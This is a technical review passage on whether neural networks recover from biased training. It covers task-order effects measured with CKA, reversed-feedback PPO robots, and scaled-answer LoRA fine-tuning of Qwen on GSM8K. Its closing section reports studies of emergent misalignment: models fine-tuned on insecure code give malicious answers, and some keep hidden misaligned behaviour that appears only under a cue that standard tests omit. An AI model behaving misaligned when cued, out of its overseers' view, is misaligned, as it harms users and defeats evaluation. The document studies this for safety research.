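After accuracy recovers, a network's internal features may still differ from those of a network with a different training history. Mutlu investigated this with pairs of small convolutional networks that started with identical weights. In each pair, one network trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for ten more. The other trained on the two groups in reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

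All the data were correct, so this experiment tests the effect of task order, not of biased data. It is still relevant because the recovery phase of a bias experiment also gives networks with different histories the same final training.

To compare two networks, one cannot simply match their units one by one, because the same feature may be in a different unit or spread over several. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for this purpose, compares how the networks relate the same images to one another. The calculation has three steps:

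1. Record each network's activity on the same set of images and subtract each unit's average.
2. For each network, make a table of the similarity between every pair of images, by multiplying their activities unit by unit and adding up the results.
3. Treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between them.

If X and Y hold the centred activities, with one row per image and one column per unit, this is equivalent to

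CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the tables are identical apart from their overall scale. Rotating all the features together, reordering the units or multiplying all the activities by a constant does not change the result.

CKA depends mostly on the strongest features. Suppose one network has a single unit that separates cats from dogs, and another has the same unit plus a second one for the animal's colour, which is unrelated to species. If the second network's two units vary equally strongly, CKA is 0.71. If the colour unit varies half as strongly as the other, CKA is 0.97. A weak feature left over from earlier training can therefore barely lower CKA. If the units that respond to a corner patch respond to nothing else, CKA doesn't detect them at all when none of the comparison images has the patch.

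Mutlu's difference score is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, measured on 2,000 test images. A pair counted as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks had at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs reached this point within 10,000 shared updates.

| Experiment | Pairs | Shared updates | Difference score | Predictions that differ |
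|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, when matched | 16 | up to 10,000 | 0.139 | 3.1% |
| Main experiment, all pairs | 20 | 10,000 | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| Longer training | 5 | 50,000 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Upright and rotated digits, when matched | 5 | up to 10,000 | 0.162 | 3.2% |

In the rotated-digit experiment, one network trained on upright digits and then on digits rotated by 90 degrees, and the other trained in the reverse order. Both tasks used all ten classes, so the difference does not depend on the tasks having separate labels.

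In the longer experiment, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. With only five pairs, the increase is uncertain (p = 0.060 in a paired t-test), but there is no sign of a decline towards zero. These networks used no weight decay, augmentation or normalisation layers. Liu and colleagues found that augmentation, weight decay and momentum together could erase the effect of a bad starting point on accuracy, so stronger regularisation might also reduce what remains of the earlier training.

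### Testing the role of inactive units

ReLU units that stop responding could preserve some effects of earlier training, because training no longer changes their incoming weights. Mutlu replaced the ReLU units with LeakyReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so a small gradient still passes through. Some of the LeakyReLU networks became unstable at the original learning rate of 0.05, so he trained both the ReLU and LeakyReLU networks at 0.04.

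After 10,000 shared updates, the scores were almost equal, at 0.130 for ReLU and 0.131 for LeakyReLU. After 50,000, they were 0.155 for ReLU and 0.115 for LeakyReLU, and 2.6% and 1.4% of predictions differed, respectively. The score was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs. The t-test gave p = 0.097 and the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0625.

This is weak evidence that inactive units help preserve the difference. Changing the activation function affects gradients throughout the network, not just in units that would otherwise be dead. The score is also sensitive to other settings. After 50,000 updates, the ReLU score was 0.190 with a learning rate of 0.05 and 0.155 with a rate of 0.04, a drop nearly as large as the one from changing the activation function.

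### How far networks drift apart by chance

Two networks with the same history can also develop different features because they train on images in a different random order. Mutlu does not report a comparison between networks that learned the tasks in the same order but saw the images in a different random order. Without this baseline, task order could account for most of the score of 0.139 or for very little of it. Reversing the tasks would add only about 0.02 if same-order pairs scored 0.12, but about 0.12 if they scored 0.02.

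In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues show why chance differences matter. They trained a network for some number of updates, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different image order and different random alterations to the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. They counted an increase of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

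When the copies separated at the very start, the barrier was so high for most networks that the error rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared when they separated later, after 2,000 updates (3% of training) for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and after about 20% of training for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Even then, the copies did not have similar weights. The final distance between the ResNet-20 copies was more than half the distance a network's weights move during training.

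A small network trained on handwritten digits had almost no barrier between its copies, even when they separated at the start of training. Chance differences might therefore be smaller in Mutlu's digit experiments than in larger image classifiers. But the small network's architecture and optimizer differed from Mutlu's, and copies with no barrier between them do not necessarily have a CKA close to 1, so this result cannot replace the missing baseline.

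In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that even tiny changes early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge, including in their internal features. This sensitivity falls rapidly as training proceeds. Mutlu's paired networks receive different images from the first update, when they are most sensitive. Much of their final difference could therefore come from this general sensitivity rather than from anything specific to learning one group of digits first.

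The missing control is a pair of networks that both learn 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, but see the images in a different order from each other during these 20 epochs, and then share the same final training. The equivalent for a transient bias is to compare an exposed network with a clean one, and clean networks with one another.

The number of differing predictions needs a similar baseline. Frankle and colleagues use the highest number possible given the error rates, which occurs when the two networks never misclassify the same image. In one comparison, two heavily pruned networks started from the same weights but were trained on the images in different orders, and each misclassified about 11% of the test images. They could have differed on at most 22% of the images and differed on about 11%, half the maximum.

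Mutlu's networks had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52% after 10,000 shared updates, so they could differ on at most 2.9% of the images on which he measured accuracy. The reported figure of 2.7% is 94% of this maximum, which is surprisingly high because networks usually fail on many of the same badly written digits. Mutlu may have counted the differing predictions on another set of images, such as the 2,000 he used for CKA, in which case the 2.7% and 2.9% figures are not directly comparable.

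The missing baseline is less of a problem for some of Mutlu's evidence. He froze the networks after 10,000 shared updates and trained a new linear classifier, or *linear probe*, on the activity of the last hidden layer. With 50 labelled images per digit, the probes were 0.58 percentage points more accurate on networks that had learned digits 0 to 4 first (p = 0.027). Chance differences between networks should not consistently favour one task order, so this result suggests that training history had an effect.

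The effect is small, and 50 images per digit was only one of four amounts that Mutlu tested. The effect remained when he repeated that test with five different starting points for the probes. The advantage averaged 0.50 points, and the difference was positive in 15 of the 20 pairs. With 500 images per digit, the advantage shrank to 0.09 points, within the 0.5-point margin he had set in advance for practical equivalence. So both kinds of network contained nearly the same information about the digits, but a new classifier needed slightly more examples to use it in one kind than in the other.

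## Exposure length in reinforcement learning and language-model fine-tuning

In the August 2026 version of their preprint *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues report that longer exposure to biased data had little measurable effect on how fast image classifiers recovered. They report a much larger effect in simulated robots, and almost none in a language model that had lost most of its accuracy on the affected questions.

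### Robots trained on reversed feedback

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error. It receives a number called the *reward* after every action. Its *return* is the total reward over an episode. The network that chooses its actions is called the *policy*. The robots in these experiments were Hopper, a single leg that must hop forwards, and Walker, which has two legs. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps.

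Zhang and colleagues trained the policies with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for 8,192 steps and record what happens.
2. Estimate the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better things went after it than the program expected in that situation.
3. Make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit that discourages changes of more than about 20% per round.
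4. Discard the records and collect new ones with the changed policy.

Each policy trained for 1 million clean steps, then 0.25 to 1 million biased steps, and then had 0.5 million clean steps to recover, with five seeds per condition. In the main experiment, the researchers flipped the sign of each advantage with probability p during the biased steps, which on average multiplies the advantage by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.3 the policy still learns in the right direction with 40% of the signal, at 0.5 the average signal is zero, and at 0.7 training favours the worse actions.

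The table shows results at p = 0.7. The returns are from the October version of the preprint, which omits the recovery phase, and the recovery scores are from the August version.

| Robot | Biased steps | Return at end of exposure | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.25 million | 336 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 1 million | 49 | 0.10 |
| Walker | 0.25 million | 1,148 | 1.41 |
| Walker | 1 million | 44 | 0.37 |

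Before the exposure, the average return was about 3,150 for Hopper and 2,290 for Walker. If both versions describe the same runs, Hopper's average return recovered to roughly 2,900 after the shortest exposure but only to about 360 after the longest.

The drop in return at the end of the exposure does not explain this difference. Hopper had already lost 89% of its return after 0.25 million biased steps, and another 0.75 million raised that figure only to 98%. A robot that falls over immediately can hardly score any lower, so further changes to the policy no longer show up in the return, though they can still make recovery take longer.

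The push model gives a rough idea of how much longer recovery should take, except that under a reversed gradient the displacement keeps growing instead of leveling off. If each biased update multiplies the distance from the best value by 1 + 0.4r, and each clean update multiplies it by 1 − r, then for a small learning rate r it takes about 0.4 clean updates to undo one biased update. Recovery would then take 0.1 million clean steps after the shortest exposure and 0.4 million after the longest, both within the budget of 0.5 million. Hopper recovered much less than this calculation predicts after the longest exposure. The calculation ignores the noise in PPO's updates and the way its optimizer rescales them, but the gap suggests that something besides the reversed gradient slowed the recovery.

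### When a policy gathers its own data

One possible explanation is the data each network trains on. An image classifier that has stopped recognising cars still gets 5,000 correctly labelled cars in every clean epoch, whereas a policy learns only from situations it reaches itself. Hopper earns about 1 point per step just for staying upright, so a policy with a return of 49 probably falls within about 50 steps. Its 8,192 steps of experience then consist of about 160 short episodes that end in falls, while a healthy policy would fill them with about eight long runs. The clean reward is correct from the first step of the recovery phase, but the damaged policy collects almost no information about how to keep running.

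The decline in recovery scores is consistent with this explanation but is not a test of it. PPO also trains a second set of outputs to predict returns, and after a long exposure these outputs predict the returns of a robot that always falls. The weights may also have grown, or units may have died, as in the studies of plasticity loss. Any of these changes could slow recovery even if the policy received ideal data.

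Zhang and colleagues also ran a condition with clean rollouts, which are recorded experience without the bias. This comes closer to a test, but the rollouts were extra data that did not count towards the recovery budget, so any benefit could come from the amount of clean data rather than its source. A better comparison would train two copies of the same damaged policy for the same number of clean steps, but start one copy's episodes in the middle of a healthy run. Both copies would still learn from their own actions, as PPO requires, but that copy would visit situations the other cannot reach.

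The experiment also lacks a comparison with a policy trained from scratch. After the longest exposure, the Hopper policy's return was so low that it had to relearn hopping almost from the beginning. If a policy with random weights also reached a return of only 360 in half a million steps, the exposure would have erased the earlier training without making the network worse at learning. If the new policy did much better, continuing from the damaged weights would be a handicap, as it was for the warm-started classifiers that Ash and Adams studied.

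### How far to trust the scores

Walker's score of 1.41 corresponds to a final return of about 2,760, a fifth above its clean reference. Walker was still learning when the exposure began, and at p = 0.3 its return even rose during the biased phase. Its recovery scores therefore reflect both recovery from damage and ordinary learning. Separating the two would require a comparison with a policy trained for the same total number of clean steps.

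At p = 0.5, recovery scores declined with exposure length for Walker but not for Hopper. Walker's decline is weak evidence because its shortest exposure lowered the return by only about 240 points, which gives the score a small denominator. Hopper's lack of decline is more informative because the longest exposure at p = 0.5 reduced its return by 84%. A large loss of performance does not by itself lead to poor recovery, although with five seeds a moderate decline in recovery scores could go unnoticed.

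In a further experiment on Hopper, the researchers subtracted 1 from every reward during the exposure. The return fell by 30 to 42%, depending on the exposure length, and the recovery scores showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues say this shift does not change the sign of the advantage, which would be true if all episodes had the same length, because every action would then lose the same amount. But a fall in Hopper ends the episode and stops the deductions, so the policy loses less return by falling than it would without the shift. The shift exactly cancels the reward for staying upright and leaves the reward for moving forwards, which may be why the policy got worse without collapsing.

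The evidence that longer exposure impairs recovery is therefore strongest at p = 0.7, where both robots show the same large decline and Hopper's denominators are all above 2,800. That fault is also the least realistic, since few real errors make feedback point the wrong way most of the time. Half a million steps are too few to show whether Hopper would have recovered eventually.

The March 2026 version of the preprint proposes a trust-weighted learner, which makes smaller updates on suspect data, and compares it with Adam and plain gradient descent on images. Smaller updates limit how far any fault can move the weights, so a learner with a lower learning rate throughout would be a useful third baseline. It would show whether estimating trust helps beyond simply making updates smaller.

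### A language model that scales its answers

The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model first trained for 500 steps on correct solutions. It then trained for 1,000 to 8,000 steps on a mix in which 40% of the examples were *target* problems, which contained a word such as "percent", "ratio" or "fraction". The final answers to target problems were 1.25 times the correct value, and all other answers were correct. In the recovery phase, the model trained for 5,000 steps on correct solutions. The experiment again used five seeds.

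| Biased steps | Accuracy on target problems | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 3,000 | 6.5% | 68.4% |
| 5,000 | 5.8% | 69.9% |
| 8,000 | 6.4% | 69.6% |

Unlike in most of the CIFAR-10 conditions, the models here had a lot of accuracy to recover. But recovery scores were between 0.94 and 0.96 at all four exposure lengths, which corresponds to a final accuracy of about 63 to 65% on the target problems. The recovered models answered five to eight fewer of the 207 test questions correctly than the clean reference did. The cause of this gap is unclear because the clean reference trained for only 500 steps, while the recovered models trained for thousands more. Long fine-tuning on a few thousand problems might lower accuracy slightly even if every answer were correct.

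The scores also give little information about how quickly the models recovered. If a step is one update on eight examples, the 5,000 steps of the recovery phase covered 40,000 examples. A model with 1,000 biased steps might have recovered after 100 clean steps and a model with 8,000 after 1,000, and their scores at step 5,000 would be the same. The experiment did show that 8,000 biased steps, more than the number of clean steps that followed, left no larger deficit at the end than 1,000 did.

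Several features of the design make recovery easy. The researchers kept the original solution text and added a final calculation. If the correct answer was 40, the training text gave the correct reasoning, then multiplied 40 by 1.25 to get 50. The model could therefore keep learning how to solve the problems throughout the exposure. To recover, it had to drop the last step, which every target problem in the clean data contradicted. The closest case among the image experiments is the consistent renaming of classes by Achille and colleagues, which also preserved the useful features.

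The original model also remained intact underneath. The researchers used *LoRA*, a method of fine-tuning that freezes the existing weights and learns a small correction to some of them:

weights in use = frozen weights + 2 × B × A

Here A and B are narrow matrices, and the factor 2 follows from the settings. The biased phase could change only A and B, so it could not erase what the model had already learned. Setting the product of A and B to zero would restore the original model exactly. Training all of a ResNet's weights overwrites the original ones, so the two results do not show that language models recover better than image classifiers.

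High accuracy after recovery would mean less if the model had trained on the test questions. The preprint does not state that the researchers excluded them, and at one point it describes the fine-tuning as using the "main/test split". The researchers probably did exclude at least the target test questions, because the target counts match GSM8K's official split of 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. The 1,164 target examples used for training are 15.6% of the official training set, and the 207 target questions are 15.7% of the test set. Pooling the two sets would have given about 1,370 target examples. This argument does not cover the other training problems, which the researchers sampled at random.

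Zhang and colleagues also tested a bias that depended on the model's own answers. Every 500 steps, they compared the model's answer to each target problem with the true answer and the scaled answer, and sometimes changed the training answer to whichever was closer. Accuracy fell to 31.0% after 200 steps and to 13.4% after 1,700. This bias is the language-model counterpart of the prediction-dependent label flips, but the published figures cover only the exposure period.

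### A second phase that pushes in the same direction

*The Viscosity of Logic* appears to contradict the Qwen result. Its direct preference optimization (DPO) experiment also used LoRA, on a model of similar size, Mistral-7B. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 did worse on a logic measure if they had first trained at β = 0.02, which the preprint attributes to hysteresis. However, the experiment did not control for training length, and the later steps may not have been a recovery phase at all.

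For each pair of answers in the DPO data, let d measure how much training has raised the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with a fixed reference model. The loss for the pair is

−log φ(βd), where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The force on d is β(1 − φ(βd)), which falls as d grows. If d has reached 200 at β = 0.02, the force is 0.02 × 0.018 = 0.00036. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the force to 0.01 × 0.119 = 0.0012, more than three times as much. If the reference model stays the same, the second phase therefore pushes the model further in the direction it was already moving. Nothing in the loss pulls the model back to where 200 steps at β = 0.01 would have left it.

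The statistical evidence is also weaker than the t-test's p-value of 0.032 suggests. The 95% interval for the difference in logic runs from 0.06 to 0.76. The same five pairs gave lower scores on following formats (−1.02 compared with −0.76, p = 0.021) and on resisting false claims (−1.71 compared with −0.75, p = 0.109). With a standard correction for three tests, none of these results would be significant at the 5% level. The logic measure averages only three questions. In the preprint's main run at β = 0.01, one of them scored +2.38 and the others −0.62 and −1.62, so a change on a single question can reverse the sign of the average.

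Even if the effect is real, it need not conflict with the Qwen result. The clean GSM8K phase trained the model on correct answers to the same kind of problem it had been getting wrong. The logic questions in the DPO experiment were a separate test, and the second phase was not designed to retrain what they measure.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

Faults in fine-tuning data can affect a model's behavior well beyond the task they appear in. When researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with hidden security flaws, it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this effect depends on exposure length. Models learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of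 the task performance. Only 2 of the 12 open models in the study became misaligned consistently.

Further fine-tuning on good answers can reverse the change quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it further on secure ones. After 35 updates on four examples each, the share of misaligned answers to 44 test prompts had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the share to 0.5%.

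Wang and colleagues propose an explanation for both the broad damage and the fast repair. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found one that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The model had presumably learned such characters from its original training text, and training on insecure code made it more likely to imitate them. Repair then requires weakening an existing feature, which should take fewer examples than learning a new ability.

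The headline figure overstated the repair. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Health advice contains no code, so it gave the model no examples to counter the habit of writing insecure code. Similarly, ordinary car pictures did not weaken the link between the patch and automobiles because they did not contain the patch.

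Other experiments also found that the general misbehaviour is easy to reverse. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 sources of misalignment with 12 repair datasets in three open models. Misalignment was low after most of the repairs, whether or not the good data resembled the bad. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the apparent speed of recovery can be misleading. Its models also seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but the lengths of the responses in the datasets largely explained the effect. The almost instant recovery was an artefact, although the researchers could still misalign and realign the models repeatedly after evening out the lengths.

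Not every model switches back and forth so easily. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), researchers alternately trained Llama 3.1 to give unsafe and safe answers. Training on one widely used safety dataset lowered the model's unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, and in later rounds the score stayed near 0.77 after either kind of training. Safety improved most when the researchers reused the misalignment dataset with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, so that each example directly opposed an earlier one. Even then, both kinds of training had less effect with each round. Unlike in emergent misalignment, the training taught unsafe answers directly.

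Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for traces that the usual test prompts miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembles the insecure training data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. That is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three seeds), and most of the ten were to two of the questions.

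The remaining effect is small, and much smaller than when the good and bad examples were mixed together. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code also appeared well behaved on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the formatting instruction. The rate was about fifty times lower in the sequential experiment, even though insecure programs made up more than a third of all the examples. The datasets differed in size, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that clean data removes much more of the effect when it follows the faulty data than when it is mixed in.

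Dubiński and colleagues' formatting instruction, like the corner patch added to a picture of a ship, restores a cue from the biased data that ordinary tests leave out. They repaired their models with general chat and got consistent results with another general set of instructions. Secure programs in the same format would be the equivalent of the marked counterexamples on CIFAR-10, and the OpenAI result on insecure code suggests that training on them would remove more of the remaining effect. The Qwen models have had no comparable test. One could give a recovered model a percentage problem together with the first words of the old scaling step, and count how often it multiplies the answer by 1.25.
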